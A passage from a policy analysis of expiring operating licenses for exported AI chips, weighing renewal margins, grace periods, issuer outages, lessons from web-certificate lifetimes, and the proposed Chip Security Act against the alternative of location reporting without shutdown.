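Short licenses are hardest on small air-gapped sites, because the labor of delivering them hardly depends on the number of chips. One storage device can hold the files for all of them. The 10,000-chip example site from the training calculations earns $219 million a year at $2.50 per chip-hour, so even daily deliveries are cheap for it. A lab with a single eight-chip server earns $175,000 at the same rate, which is less than daily deliveries would cost. Weekly deliveries would take 24 percent of that income and monthly ones 6 percent.

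Petrie's 2025 design also requires air-gapped sites to send out 10 kilobytes of requests per chip, which Petrie acknowledges may raise fears of leaks. At the example site, each renewal would send out about 100 megabytes of random numbers. A security officer could not distinguish these from encrypted secrets, so daily renewal would mean approving such a file every day.

### When the issuer cannot sign

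Suppose a fault stops the issuer from signing anything for a time L. Each owner first applies for renewal when the chip has the renewal margin (M) left before it would stop, and the new license replaces the old one. A chip therefore has T + G left just after a renewal and M left just before the next. If renewal dates are spread evenly, the chips' remaining times are spread evenly between M and T + G when the fault begins.

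An outage shorter than M stops no chips, because even the chip closest to lapsing can wait it out. A longer outage stops every chip that had less than L left:

- Share of chips stopped = (L − M) / (T + G − M)

The share reaches 100 percent when L equals T + G. Without grace, a four-day outage stops a quarter of the chips on 7-day licenses renewed three days early, since (4 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 1/4. It stops none on 30-day licenses renewed ten days early.

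| Outage | 1-day licenses, renewed 12 hours early | 7-day licenses, renewed 3 days early | 30-day licenses, renewed 10 days early | 90-day licenses, renewed 30 days early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | None | None | None | None |
| 1 day | All | None | None | None |
| 4 days | All | 25 percent | None | None |
| 7 days | All | All | None | None |
| 14 days | All | All | 20 percent | None |
| 30 days | All | All | All | None |

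In the four-day case, a quarter of the chips stop at different times during the last day, and each is down for half a day on average. In a fleet of a million chips, that is 125,000 lost chip-days, worth $7.5 million at $2.50 per chip-hour.

Replacing the old license wastes the time left on it. An owner who renews a 7-day license three days early has to renew every four days, or 91 times a year instead of 52. The issuer could add the new license's seven days to the time left on the old one. Owners would then renew every seven days, and the four-day outage would stop 14 percent of chips. But a diverted chip would run for an average of 6.5 days after discovery, compared with 5 if each license replaces the last.

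Outages at certificate issuers suggest that a margin of a few days covers most technical faults. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives out free website certificates, could not issue any for part of July 21, 2025. Its incident report, *2025.07.21 Complete API outage* (2025), puts full recovery 7 hours and 47 minutes after the outage began. An upgrade had broken the internal servers that look up network addresses. The monitoring tools also depended on those servers, so engineers struggled to see whether their repairs were working. An outage of that length would stop 26 percent of chips on one-day licenses if owners renewed two hours before expiry, and none if they renewed 12 hours before.

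Issuers also stop issuing certificates on purpose. On May 8, 2026, Let's Encrypt halted issuance after finding that some of its own certificates lacked a required field (Let's Encrypt, *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU*, 2026). The halt affected customers of the internet company Cloudflare for 1.3 hours (IsDown, *Certificate Issuance through Let's Encrypt unavailable*, 2026). Google Trust Services, Google's certificate issuer, announced a forced halt on February 17, 2026. If an issuer of operating licenses suspected that its signing key had been stolen, it might have to stop for much longer than a few hours.

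Requiring several signatures makes outages more likely. Suppose three regulators must all sign, and each is unavailable 1 percent of the time for unrelated reasons. Renewal then fails about 3 percent of the time. Petrie also mentions accepting signatures from a fraction of the regulators, such as two-thirds. If any two of the three can sign, renewal fails 0.03 percent of the time, but a thief then needs two keys instead of three. A political dispute could still block renewals for weeks if it led two regulators to refuse.

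In Petrie's 2025 design, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off. This makes a stolen chip useless on arrival, but it also means that lawful owners depend on the issuer at every restart. A chip that restarts while the issuer is down stays off until the issuer recovers, even if it had weeks left, so renewing early does not help. If each chip restarts once a month at a random time, an eight-hour outage stops about 1 percent of them, or 110 chips at the example site.

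### The rush after an outage

Owners may have to wait for renewals long after the original fault is fixed. The cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps a lease on each of its physical servers and renews it every few minutes. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a night in October 2025 when a database fault blocked these renewals in Northern Virginia for about 2.6 hours. When the database came back, the control software tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out and went back in the queue. Engineers had no prepared procedure for this. They restored all the leases about three hours after the database recovered by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the control machines.

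Customers' machines that were already running kept working that night because a lapsed lease only prevented changes such as new launches, whereas AI chips with lapsed operating licenses would have stopped.

The rush to renew after an outage can double the loss. In the four-day outage example, a million chips normally renew every four days, or 250,000 a day. By the end of the outage, all million are waiting to renew and 250,000 have stopped. If the issuer can sign for 500,000 chips a day and takes requests in the order they arrived, it needs two days to clear the queue. Licenses keep expiring at 250,000 a day in the meantime, so the number of stopped chips takes a full day to fall to zero. That adds another 125,000 chip-days and brings the loss to $15 million. Random order would be worse, because the issuer would spend some of its capacity on chips whose licenses still had days left.

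Signing is fast enough that an issuer could provide far more than double its normal signing capacity. The location tests or human reviews required before signing are more likely to cause the delay. An issuer could suspend these checks during a recovery, but it would then renew the licenses of some diverted chips.

### One lapsed chip can stop a training job

While a large model trains, thousands of chips exchange results after every step and wait for each other. If one stops, the whole job can stop until the operator swaps in a spare. A day's halt at the example site wastes $600,000 of computing time (10,000 chips × 24 hours × $2.50 per chip-hour), plus any work done since the job last saved its state.

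The outage formula, which counts chips one by one, badly underestimates this loss. Suppose the site's 10,000 chips have 7-day licenses, each renewed three days before it expires, with renewals spread evenly over the four-day cycle. After three days of an outage, one chip lapses every 35 seconds. A hundred spares would last less than an hour, even if they all had valid licenses. A four-day outage therefore halts the job for nearly all of the last day, although only a quarter of the chips lapse.

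If all 10,000 licenses have the same date, there is a three-in-four chance that none lapse. Otherwise they all lapse together at some point in the last day, and the job loses half a day on average. The expected loss is an eighth of a day, or $75,000, compared with nearly $600,000 when the dates are spread out. Chips that work on the same job should therefore renew together.

Matching dates do weaken security. A smuggler who takes over the whole site just after a renewal can use every chip for a full week, whereas with staggered dates the first licenses would run out after three days.

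They also do not prevent faults that affect one chip at a time, such as a damaged file. If one renewal in a million fails and nobody fixes the problem before the license lapses, 10,000 chips on daily licenses would have between three and four such failures a year. With 30-day licenses, they would have about one every eight years. Spare chips can cover these failures because they rarely happen at the same time.

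Different sites should renew on different dates. If every owner in a country renewed on the first of the month, an outage would stop the same number of chips on average as with staggered dates, but some outages would stop none and others would stop all of them. The issuer would also receive a month's requests in one day. Renewal dates bunch together after a long outage, because everyone gets a new license within a short time.

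Let's Encrypt's servers send renewal times to each certificate holder's software, and in May 2026 Let's Encrypt used this system to ask holders of affected certificates to renew immediately. An issuer of operating licenses could use similar messages to give each site one renewal date for all its chips and to spread out the sites' renewals again after an outage.

### How the web is shortening its certificates

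The best evidence on making a large industry renew more often comes from website certificates. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules, passed *Ballot SC081v3*, which cuts the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five issuers voted in favor, five abstained and none voted against. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also supported it. The limit fell to 200 days on March 15, 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029, according to Encryption Consulting's *Stronger Security with TLS Certificates in 47-day Validity by 2029*.

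Two of the forum's reasons apply directly to chips. A certificate records facts that were true when it was issued, and they are more likely to have changed as it ages. Canceling a certificate early also works badly because the cancellation has to reach every browser, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. The same problem led Petrie and colleagues to reject stop signals. The forum also expects shorter lifetimes to push owners toward automation. It gives no calculation for the 47-day figure, and it spread the change over four years partly because it couldn't foresee all the effects.

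That slow reduction is the opposite of Aarne and Petrie's plan for firmware, which starts with short lifetimes so that early bugs get fixed, and lengthens them later. Starting with long certificates gave owners time to automate renewal. An operating license scheme would begin with untested renewal software at every site, which is a reason to start with longer licenses and shorten them later.

Let's Encrypt is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require. When it opened in 2015, it chose 90 days, which was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand (*Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*). The default is due to drop to 64 days in February 2027 and to 45 days in February 2028 (*Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*). Owners have been able to choose certificates that last about six days since January 2026. Let's Encrypt has no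 plan to make these the default, because not everyone has automated their renewals (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*).

TWCA, one of the certificate issuers that abstained from the vote, called cutting certificate lifetimes from 100 days to 47 "too drastic", according to Scott Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*. TWCA said nobody could show users how much risk remained at 100 days, and it feared that sites unable to automate renewal would give up encryption altogether. Similarly, chip owners who can't automate renewal might buy from makers outside the licensing scheme.

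Feisty Duck's *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty seven days* says owners will have to upgrade or replace old equipment. It also warns about the public logs that record each new certificate. Three of these logs had failed and shut down within a month, before the shorter limits began. The equivalent for chips would be the servers that run location tests, since a chip cannot renew its license if the test is unavailable.

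The ballot also cuts how long an issuer may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain, from 398 days to 10. Let's Encrypt plans to allow only 7 hours. Reusing a check can shorten an outage. In July 2025, site owners with a recent check on file could renew again after about two and a half hours, while the others waited nearly eight. An issuer of operating licenses could likewise accept last week's location test while its test servers were down, but a chip diverted since that test would get another license.

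### When to renew, and what went wrong in 2026

Let's Encrypt advises owners to renew about two-thirds of the way through a certificate's life. The Electronic Frontier Foundation says its popular renewal program, Certbot, does the same, but renews at the halfway point if the lifetime is under ten days. For operating licenses, these rules would leave 30 days between renewal and expiry on a 90-day license, ten days on a 30-day license, three and a half days on a weekly one, and 12 hours on a daily one. To survive a four-day outage when renewing at the two-thirds point, an owner would need a license of at least 12 days.

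Renewal software has to adapt when certificate lifetimes change. A program that renews every 60 days works with 90-day certificates but will let every 45-day certificate expire. Let's Encrypt therefore recommends setting up alerts for missed renewals and advises against renewing by hand.

Large organizations still miss renewals. Outlook users lost access to Microsoft 365 on August 31, 2026, and the error messages suggested that Microsoft had let a certificate expire, according to Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026). On November 15, expired certificates blocked traffic through a service run by the networking company ngrok, according to outages.live's *ngrok* (2026).

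Sometimes the renewal succeeds but never takes effect. British Airways passengers apparently lost in-flight Wi-Fi in late November because of an expired certificate. The cause is unknown, but 12happy's *Certificate renewed but still expired?* (2026) relays one theory that someone had renewed the certificate a month ahead, but the server kept using the old copy because nobody had reloaded it.

A chip could fail in the same way. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip checks stored licenses only when it starts up or its meter reaches zero. If the owner loads a file for the wrong chip ten days early, nobody finds out until the chip stops, too late to use the ten-day margin to replace the file. The chip should check each license on arrival, as the security blocks in the 2025 design do.

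Unexpected replacements can also take a long time. In October 2026, the issuer GoDaddy found that 404,607 of its certificates did not match its own published policy, and it had five days under the rules to cancel them. It canceled 170,566, or 42 percent, by the deadline, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *GoDaddy*, an incident report that the company filed with the maker of the Firefox browser. GoDaddy said it was still working with customers, including government, financial and health organizations, to replace and cancel the rest. If slow replacement by customers caused much of the delay, a five-day margin may be too short for owners who renew by hand, even if it is ample for those who automate renewal.

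The 2026 failures do not show whether very short lifetimes cause more outages. As of July, the vast majority of Let's Encrypt's certificates still lasted 90 days, and owners had to opt in to anything shorter.

### Where the comparison with certificates fails

A website owner can get a certificate from any issuer. During Let's Encrypt's halt in May 2026, Cloudflare could still supply certificates from Google. Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026) reports that the issuer eMudhra decided to leave the web certificate business. Its customers could move to a competitor.

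An AI chip accepts only signatures that match the public keys inside it, and in Petrie's 2025 design those keys are part of the circuit. If the issuer closed or lost its signing keys, the owner would have no other source of licenses and the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups of the signing keys in different places.

When a website's certificate expires, browsers warn visitors away, but the server keeps running and its owner can fix the problem by installing a new file. An expired operating license stops the computation itself, and a training job may need hours to restart even after the new license arrives. Website owners can therefore tolerate a rate of missed renewals that would be too high for a data center with 10,000 chips.

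## What a grace period adds

If a chip runs at full speed during its grace period and nobody has to approve anything, the grace period has the same effect as a longer license. A 30-day license with a 7-day grace period and a 37-day license both stop the chip on day 37. Under either one, an owner who first applies for renewal on day 20 has 17 days to get it, and a smuggler whose application the issuer refuses on day 20 can use the chip for 17 more days.

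A grace period adds something more only if the designer attaches a condition to it. It could set off an alarm, limit the chip to less work, be capped at a few days a year, or require emergency approval. Suppose two chips each have a 30-day license and up to 7 days' grace. One is at an honest site that can't renew between day 20 and day 34 because of an outage. The other has been diverted, and the issuer refuses to renew its license.

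| Kind of grace | Work the honest site loses | Full-speed work the diverted chip does after day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 days | None |
| Full speed, no conditions | None | 7 days |
| Full speed, with an alarm on day 30 | None | 7 days |
| Full speed, at most 7 days a year | None, but only 3 grace days remain | Up to 7 days |
| Half speed | 2 days | 3.5 days |
| 1 percent speed | Almost 4 days | 1.7 hours |
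| Emergency license | None, if it arrives by day 30 | None, if the emergency issuer knows of the refusal |

### Alarms, slower chips and yearly limits

An alarm at expiry helps an honest owner who hasn't noticed that a renewal failed, for example because nobody loaded the new file. But a 37-day license with a warning on day 30 helps just as much. If the chip has been diverted, only the smuggler gets the alarm.

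The issuer can learn something from late renewals without any message from the chip. If one renewal in a thousand runs past its expiry date, a million chips on 30-day licenses produce about 33 late cases a day, few enough for staff to phone the owners. The calls would reveal stolen chips but wouldn't catch a dishonest owner who applies on time. An application deadline on day 20 would expose the same thefts ten days sooner. Petrie and colleagues suggest something similar for states that bind their chips to agreed rules for a fixed time. Each state would renew its commitment well before it expired, so the others would have some warning if one meant to back out.

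Slowing the chip improves the trade-off only if the first few percent of performance are worth more to the honest owner than to the smuggler. Otherwise, it cuts the benefit to both in the same proportion. RAND's offline licensing scheme would drop an expired chip to 1 percent of its performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that speed, the 10,000-chip example site would need about eight years to perform 10^25 operations, instead of 29 days. An honest owner could still run diagnostics and perhaps save some data, but could not train. A single chip running at 1 percent would hold up a whole training job.

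A chip could also slow down only some of its functions, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out. Slowing the links between chips would hamper large training runs, but a single chip could still answer users' questions with a small model. That would help a lawful company keep serving its customers, but it would also help a smuggler who rents out chips, so this kind of grace period works mainly against buyers who want to train models. Even against them, it may become less effective over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

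Another option is to allow only approved work. In the baseline ruleset that Petrie and colleagues discuss, authorities could sign particular tasks as safe, such as running a named model with its safeguards in place, and a chip could do those tasks without a license. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in these rules later, because it is hard to force owners to update them.

A yearly limit on grace days does less against smugglers than it seems to. A chip that the issuer has refused for good needs grace only once, so a limit of 7 days a year still lets it run for up to 7 more days. But the limit stops owners from routinely using grace to put off renewal checks. Suppose each check catches 20 percent of diverted chips, and a smuggler always renews on the last day of grace. Checks then come every 37 days instead of every 30, and the chip runs for 166.5 days on average. With a limit of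 7 grace days a year, the average is about 142 days.

A yearly allowance of seven grace days can hurt honest sites with bad luck. A site that needs four days in March and four more in October would be down for one day. Counting the days is fairly easy with calendar licenses, because the issuer can see the gap between expiry and renewal and write the remaining grace into the next license. A chip should also have to receive a valid license between uses of grace. Otherwise, a chip that has been refused renewal could use the whole year's allowance on consecutive days.

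### Why a chip cannot recognize an outage

A grace period would be much safer if the chip allowed it only during a real outage. The argument that a chip can't enforce this limit by itself has four steps.

1. A chip learns about the issuer only through messages, and whoever holds the chip decides which messages reach it.
2. When the issuer is down, no new license arrives.
3. When the issuer refuses, no new license arrives either. The issuer could send a signed refusal, but the holder would block it.
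4. The chip therefore receives the same information in both cases and has to act the same way in both.

Any grace that carries an honest site through a week's outage therefore also gives a refused chip a week.

How much an extra week matters depends on who has the chip. It hardly helps a commercial buyer earn back the chip's price, but it gives the 10,000-chip example site almost three-quarters of the computation needed to train DeepSeek-V3.

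A grace period is also worthwhile only if long outages are fairly common. If a million chips have 30-day licenses that are renewed ten days early, a 14-day outage would stop a fifth of them for two days on average. A week's grace would prevent that loss of 400,000 chip-days. If such an outage happens once in ten years, the grace saves lawful owners an average of 40,000 chip-days a year. If the issuer refuses to renew 10,000 diverted chips a year, the same grace gives their holders 70,000 extra chip-days. Both frequencies are guesses, but a few days of grace for everybody could easily help smugglers more than lawful owners.

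The solution is to give honest sites a message that refused chips can't get. The argument doesn't rule this out, because people who know about the refusal then make the decision.

### Emergency licenses from a second issuer

A second issuer could sign short emergency licenses whenever the first is down. If each is unavailable 1 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down 0.01 percent of the time. Honest sites can get their licenses from the backup, which can still reject refused chips if its list of refusals is up to date. If the list is a week old, any chip refused during that week can get one more license.

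Nvidia already sells a similar backup system for its virtual GPU licenses. A customer can run up to nine license servers, and if the main one fails, the backup that has been running longest takes over. According to Nvidia, the main server continually sends the others its records of who holds which license. This protects well against a broken machine, but not against a faulty update or stolen signing key that affects every server, so a backup for AI chips should have its own key and preferably its own software.

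These servers can run in the customer's own building, disconnected from Nvidia, with a license file that lasts three years. For AI chips, that would be a mistake unless the owner were very trustworthy. Even if the chips had to renew their licenses every day, a dishonest owner could keep renewing them from the local server until its file expired, so the effective license length would be three years.

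A second signing key for emergency licenses gives thieves another key to steal. If each emergency license lasts three days and the chip accepts only two before it needs a regular one, a thief with the emergency key gains only six days per chip. The chip must store the number of emergency licenses it has used so that a restart doesn't reset the limit. If the keys are built into the circuit, as in Petrie's 2025 design, the designer also has to choose the second issuer before the chip is made.

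Two issuers may also disagree. Petrie and colleagues mention a scheme in which a license from any one of several governments is enough. It would survive almost any outage, but an owner refused by one government could ask another. Aarne and Petrie worry that firmware could be approved secretly in a similar way. One of their remedies is to keep each signing key inside a device that numbers everything it signs, which would make a hidden signature easier to notice, though they leave the details to later research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists as an open question what to do when several regulators must all sign and one doesn't respond.

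A simpler version needs no second key. The issuer signs one spare license per chip in advance and leaves the spares with a custodian, who releases them only in an outage and only for chips in good standing. If the custodian is corrupt, each chip gains at most one spare license. This version suits Petrie's 2024 design better than the 2025 one, where the spare license becomes useless as soon as the chip restarts or accepts another license.

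### A signed notice of outage

The issuer could instead publish one signed notice that grants every chip, say, five more days. Signing one notice is much quicker than checking and signing a million licenses, so it would also help with the rush after an outage. The key that signs the notice would have to be on a separate machine, since the fault may have disabled the main machine.

A smuggler can copy a notice that works on every chip, so the issuer could include a list of refused chips. The smuggler couldn't remove the list without invalidating the signature. At eight bytes per chip, a list of 450,000 chips would take up only 3.6 megabytes. The firmware on an ordinary AI chip could search it, but the tiny security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design probably could not.

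A chip that counts clock cycles can't tell the date, so a smuggler could also save a notice from March and use it after the chip is refused a license in June. Each new license could cancel all earlier notices, leaving only those published since the chip's last renewal. Granting grace by notice is better than permanent grace, because a refused chip gains nothing in months without an outage. But notices cover only faults at the issuer, and the issuer won't publish a general notice when a digger cuts the cable to one data center.

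### Satellite links and couriers

If a cut cable stops a license from arriving, the better remedy is to deliver a real license by one of the emergency routes that Petrie suggests. An honest site then gets its license a few hours or days late, without any license going to a chip that was refused one.

The amount of data is no obstacle. Even in the 2025 design, the example site's 100 megabytes of requests would take 13 minutes to send over a satellite link of one megabit per second. A courier is riskier in that design, because if the site lost power during the trip, the licenses would not work when they arrived.

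The renewal check may cause more trouble than delivering the license. A satellite link can add delay, which matters if the issuer requires a location test. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that regulators could assume the worst when slow responses leave a chip's location in doubt. An honest site using its emergency link might then fail the test, so the issuer should test that link beforehand and record its normal response time.

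### Grace rules in existing license systems

Commercial software offers little guidance on how long a grace period should be. The 20 minutes and 24 hours that Nvidia allows an unlicensed virtual GPU are a kind of grace period before a license is obtained instead of after it expires, and Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* gives no reason for either figure. The clock starts when the machine boots, so a restart presumably resets it. This would hardly matter for office software, but a smuggler could restart AI chips every day to renew the grace period.

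GE's industrial software lets the customer choose a lease of 7 to 54 days, with a default of 21, according to the help page *Modifying Lease Expiry Period*. The page doesn't explain these numbers either.

The only documented reason for choosing a particular lease length favors a shorter lease. When a virtual machine crashes, its license can remain unavailable to other machines for seven days, and Nvidia (2025) advises customers with this problem to shorten the lease. AI chips would not have this problem, because each operating license belongs to one chip and doesn't come from a shared pool that could run out.

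RAND compared its 1 percent fallback with Intel On Demand, which sold licenses to switch on extra features in server processors. That precedent has since weakened. TechSpot reports that Intel archived the project's code in November 2025 and no longer plans to support it.

### Working out the length

Since other systems don't supply a number, the designer has to add up how long a repair takes. The renewal margin must cover the time to notice a failed renewal, the time to fix the fault or deliver a license another way, and the time to load it. Grace is whatever part of that margin early renewal doesn't already provide:

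- Grace needed = time to notice + time to repair or deliver + time to load − time between first application and expiry

If the result is negative, the site needs no grace period. The eight-hour figure matches the Let's Encrypt outage of July 2025, but the other figures are guesses because Petrie gives no repair or delivery times.

| | Automated site with internet | Air-gapped site staffed on weekdays |
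|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | 4 hours | 3 days (a long weekend) |
| Repair or delivery | 8 hours | 2 days |
| Second try, if the first file is bad | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Load the license | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Margin needed | 14 hours | 7.5 days |

If licenses are renewed on the schedule that certificate software uses, with 10 days left on a 30-day license and 30 days left on a 90-day license, neither site needs a grace period. On 7-day licenses renewed halfway through, the automated site needs none and the air-gapped site needs four days. On daily licenses renewed 12 hours early, the automated site needs two hours and the air-gapped site needs seven days. A queue at the issuer would add to the time needed. After a four-day outage with two days of backlog, the last owner in line needs a margin of at least six days.

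Renewing earlier is usually a better way to allow more time for renewal than adding a grace period. Suppose an owner with 30-day licenses applies on day 27, which leaves three days to renew, but needs ten. A seven-day grace period would provide the extra time, but it would move the last day a chip can run without a new license from day 30 to day 37. Applying on day 20 also allows ten days and keeps the last day at 30. If each new license replaces the old one, a diverted chip runs for an average of 20 days after the diversion is discovered with early renewal, compared with 23.5 days with the grace period.

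This arrangement requires about 18 renewals a year instead of 13 or 14. The extra renewals would add no noticeable work at an automated site. An air-gapped site, at the $800 per delivery assumed earlier, would pay about $3,800 more a year, which might matter to a small lab but would not matter to a large data center.

Early renewal can't keep a chip running through an outage longer than its license. A site with daily licenses needs a grace period or a stock of licenses to survive a four-day outage. But a daily license with four days' grace is the same as a five-day license that the owner renews every day, and calling it a five-day license makes it clearer how long a stolen chip will run.

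Early renewal also doesn't help chips that lose their allowance at power-off. If a storm cut both the power and the network cable, a day of grace at every start would let a site with these chips run again, but it would also let a thief run a stolen chip forever by restarting it every day. The chip could burn a fuse for each grace period and allow only ten in its lifetime, which would limit the thief to ten days. A tested satellite link or a second license issuer would help the honest site just as well without helping the thief.

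## The case for no expiry at all

A critic of expiring licenses can agree that chip smuggling is a serious problem and still think that no chip should shut itself off. Instead, chips would report their location or inspectors would visit them, and courts would punish smugglers. Lawful owners would not lose computing time because an issuer's server failed or a courier was late.

Critics argue that the risk of getting caught already deters smugglers, that any expiry date creates a single point of failure, and that foreign buyers will avoid hardware whose license another state can let lapse. Some of these objections apply to every operating license, and others only to short ones.

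### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal for reporting without shutdown is the Chip Security Act. Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a detailed version to the annual defense bill in June. It would require advanced AI chips that companies export, or transfer within a foreign country, to have a "chip security mechanism", which means some reliable way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Chips inside the United States are exempt. The Commerce Department could accept any of the following, and could set different requirements for different regions and buyers:

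- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another firm that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- location tests in which the chip answers a trusted server
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The text doesn't direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". An operating license would presumably count as one. But the clause doesn't forbid such a mechanism, and it leaves Commerce's other export-control powers intact, so Commerce might still be able to make an operating license a condition of an export license, as CNAS suggested.

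| Step | Deadline after enactment | Date if enacted on December 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to require | 210 days | July 29, 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | September 27, 2027 |
| Final rule, and exported chips need a mechanism | One year | December 31, 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years | December 31, 2028 |
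| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | Two years after that assessment | December 31, 2030 |

Rehman thinks these deadlines are far too long and notes that the May 2025 version of the bill allowed only 180 days for the first mechanisms. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits do not have to be random, which gives smugglers time to prepare, as the replicas in the Super Micro case suggest.

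The text also became weaker between March and June. The March version, which Rehman quotes, required the final rule to make companies tell Commerce whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under Huizenga's version, the rule "may" include this duty but doesn't have to. Without that duty, a chip could fail its location test and the government might never find out.

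The Act's prospects improved in the second half of 2026. In July, the Senate's main package of changes to the defense bill was due to include the Act and two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On November 10, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still described inclusion as only possible. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott signaled his support for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

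*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed and that congressional leaders planned to release the defense package within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, although its final terms may differ from Huizenga's.

Chip makers have disputed whether even this much is possible. In March, the head of their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (*SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, 2026). Nvidia, a member of the group, apparently disagreed in private. MIT Technology Review reported in November that Nvidia's representatives had told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said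 they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to Newsroom America.

Foster's account is plausible. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have already demonstrated signal-delay location tests on Nvidia's H100. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Nvidia's own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips.

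Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the think tank CSET that location tests are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to show which warehouse a chip is in. Nvidia has also not said when its foreign cloud customers must start using its location verification tool. Location verification is not evidence that a chip could securely enforce an expiry date, which is harder than reporting where it is.

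### Whether detection deters smugglers

Location reporting can prevent a lot of smuggling without disabling any chips, because large schemes buy from the same suppliers for months or years. Suppose a front company buys 800 chips a month and sends them all to China for 20 months, for a total of 16,000. If missing location reports exposed the company after two months and its suppliers stopped selling to it, it would divert only 1,600. Other middlemen would see that they were likely to be caught early and would be risking prison for little profit.

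Better reporting also weakens the case for expiry. If it prevented 90 percent of diversions, operating licenses would have a tenth as many diverted chips to stop but would burden lawful owners just as much. Some critics would rather not track chips at all. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* recommends more money and staff for the Commerce bureau that enforces export controls.

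Some evidence suggests that enforcement already works. Smuggled B300 servers became scarce and far more expensive in China during 2026, and prosecutions and tighter rules probably contributed to the shortage. But a smuggler who can get a server for around $600,000 can now make more than $2 million on it, which is enough to pay for a lot of deception. According to Mollman, Jensen Huang told senators in December that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards, but he also admitted that smuggling continues.

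The more basic problem is that detection alone leaves the chip running. In the example, the buyer would still have 1,600 working chips. A smuggler who moved as fast as those in the Super Micro case allegedly did could get far more chips out before the first report went missing. American courts can punish a middleman in California or Texas but can seldom reach the buyer in China who ends up with the hardware. Expiry directly reduces what that buyer will pay for the chips.

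If reporting and prosecution stopped nearly all smuggling, a license of any length would be unnecessary. The scale of smuggling in 2024 and 2025 shows that the old methods were not enough. It doesn't show how well automatic reporting would work, because hardly anyone was using it yet. A government could try reporting first and add expiry if many chips still went missing, provided the chips it exported in the meantime could accept licenses later. The location reports could then also serve as renewal checks.

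### A single point of failure

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., made the security argument in an August 2025 company blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He prefers "defense in depth", in which several layers of protection ensure that one flaw can't shut down a whole system.

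His historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the U.S. National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted users' communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found basic flaws in it, and users did not trust it. The comparison with operating licenses is only partly fair, because a key that signs licenses does not let its holder read anyone's data. But the Clipper Chip shows that a central control built into every device can have flaws its designers missed, which would be a serious problem in a chip that cannot run without a license.

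Reber's post is about controls that could disable a chip "without user knowledge and consent", whereas a buyer would know about an operating license before paying. A license also gives a hacker less power than a remote stop command. A hacker who stole the key for a stop command could shut down every chip within reach at once. A stolen license key could keep smuggled chips running, but it couldn't be used to stop anyone else's. To do that, the hacker would have to prevent the issuer from signing new licenses until the existing ones ran out.

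Expiry is worse than a remote stop command if the issuer disappears, because chips with a stop command would keep running, while chips with expiring licenses would eventually shut down whether the licenses last a week or a year.

Ordinary outages are mainly a problem for short licenses. If an owner replaces each one-year license after six months, no outage shorter than six months would stop the owner's chips. All the technical faults at certificate issuers described earlier were much shorter than that.

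Such long licenses also give up much of the benefit. A diverted chip would run for about nine months on average after the issuer discovered the diversion. In that time, the 10,000-chip example site could perform 9.5 × 10^25 operations, about two and a half times what Llama 3.1 405B required. Nine months is still much less than five years, and a commercial buyer would lose money if the issuer discovered the diversion within about six months. Even a very long license therefore limits how long a diverted chip can run, which reporting alone can't do.

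Several issuers reduce the danger further. But they don't help if the fault is in the part of the chip that checks licenses, because every chip of that model would have the same fault. They also don't help if one government controls all the issuers and orders them to refuse licenses.

Reber lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the uses of Nvidia's processors. Most of these systems would not need operating licenses if the law covered only chips designed or marketed for AI data centers, as Huizenga's amendment does. Hospitals may still come to depend on models that run in those data centers, so the issuer might have to give some sites longer licenses or an exemption.

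### What foreign buyers would accept

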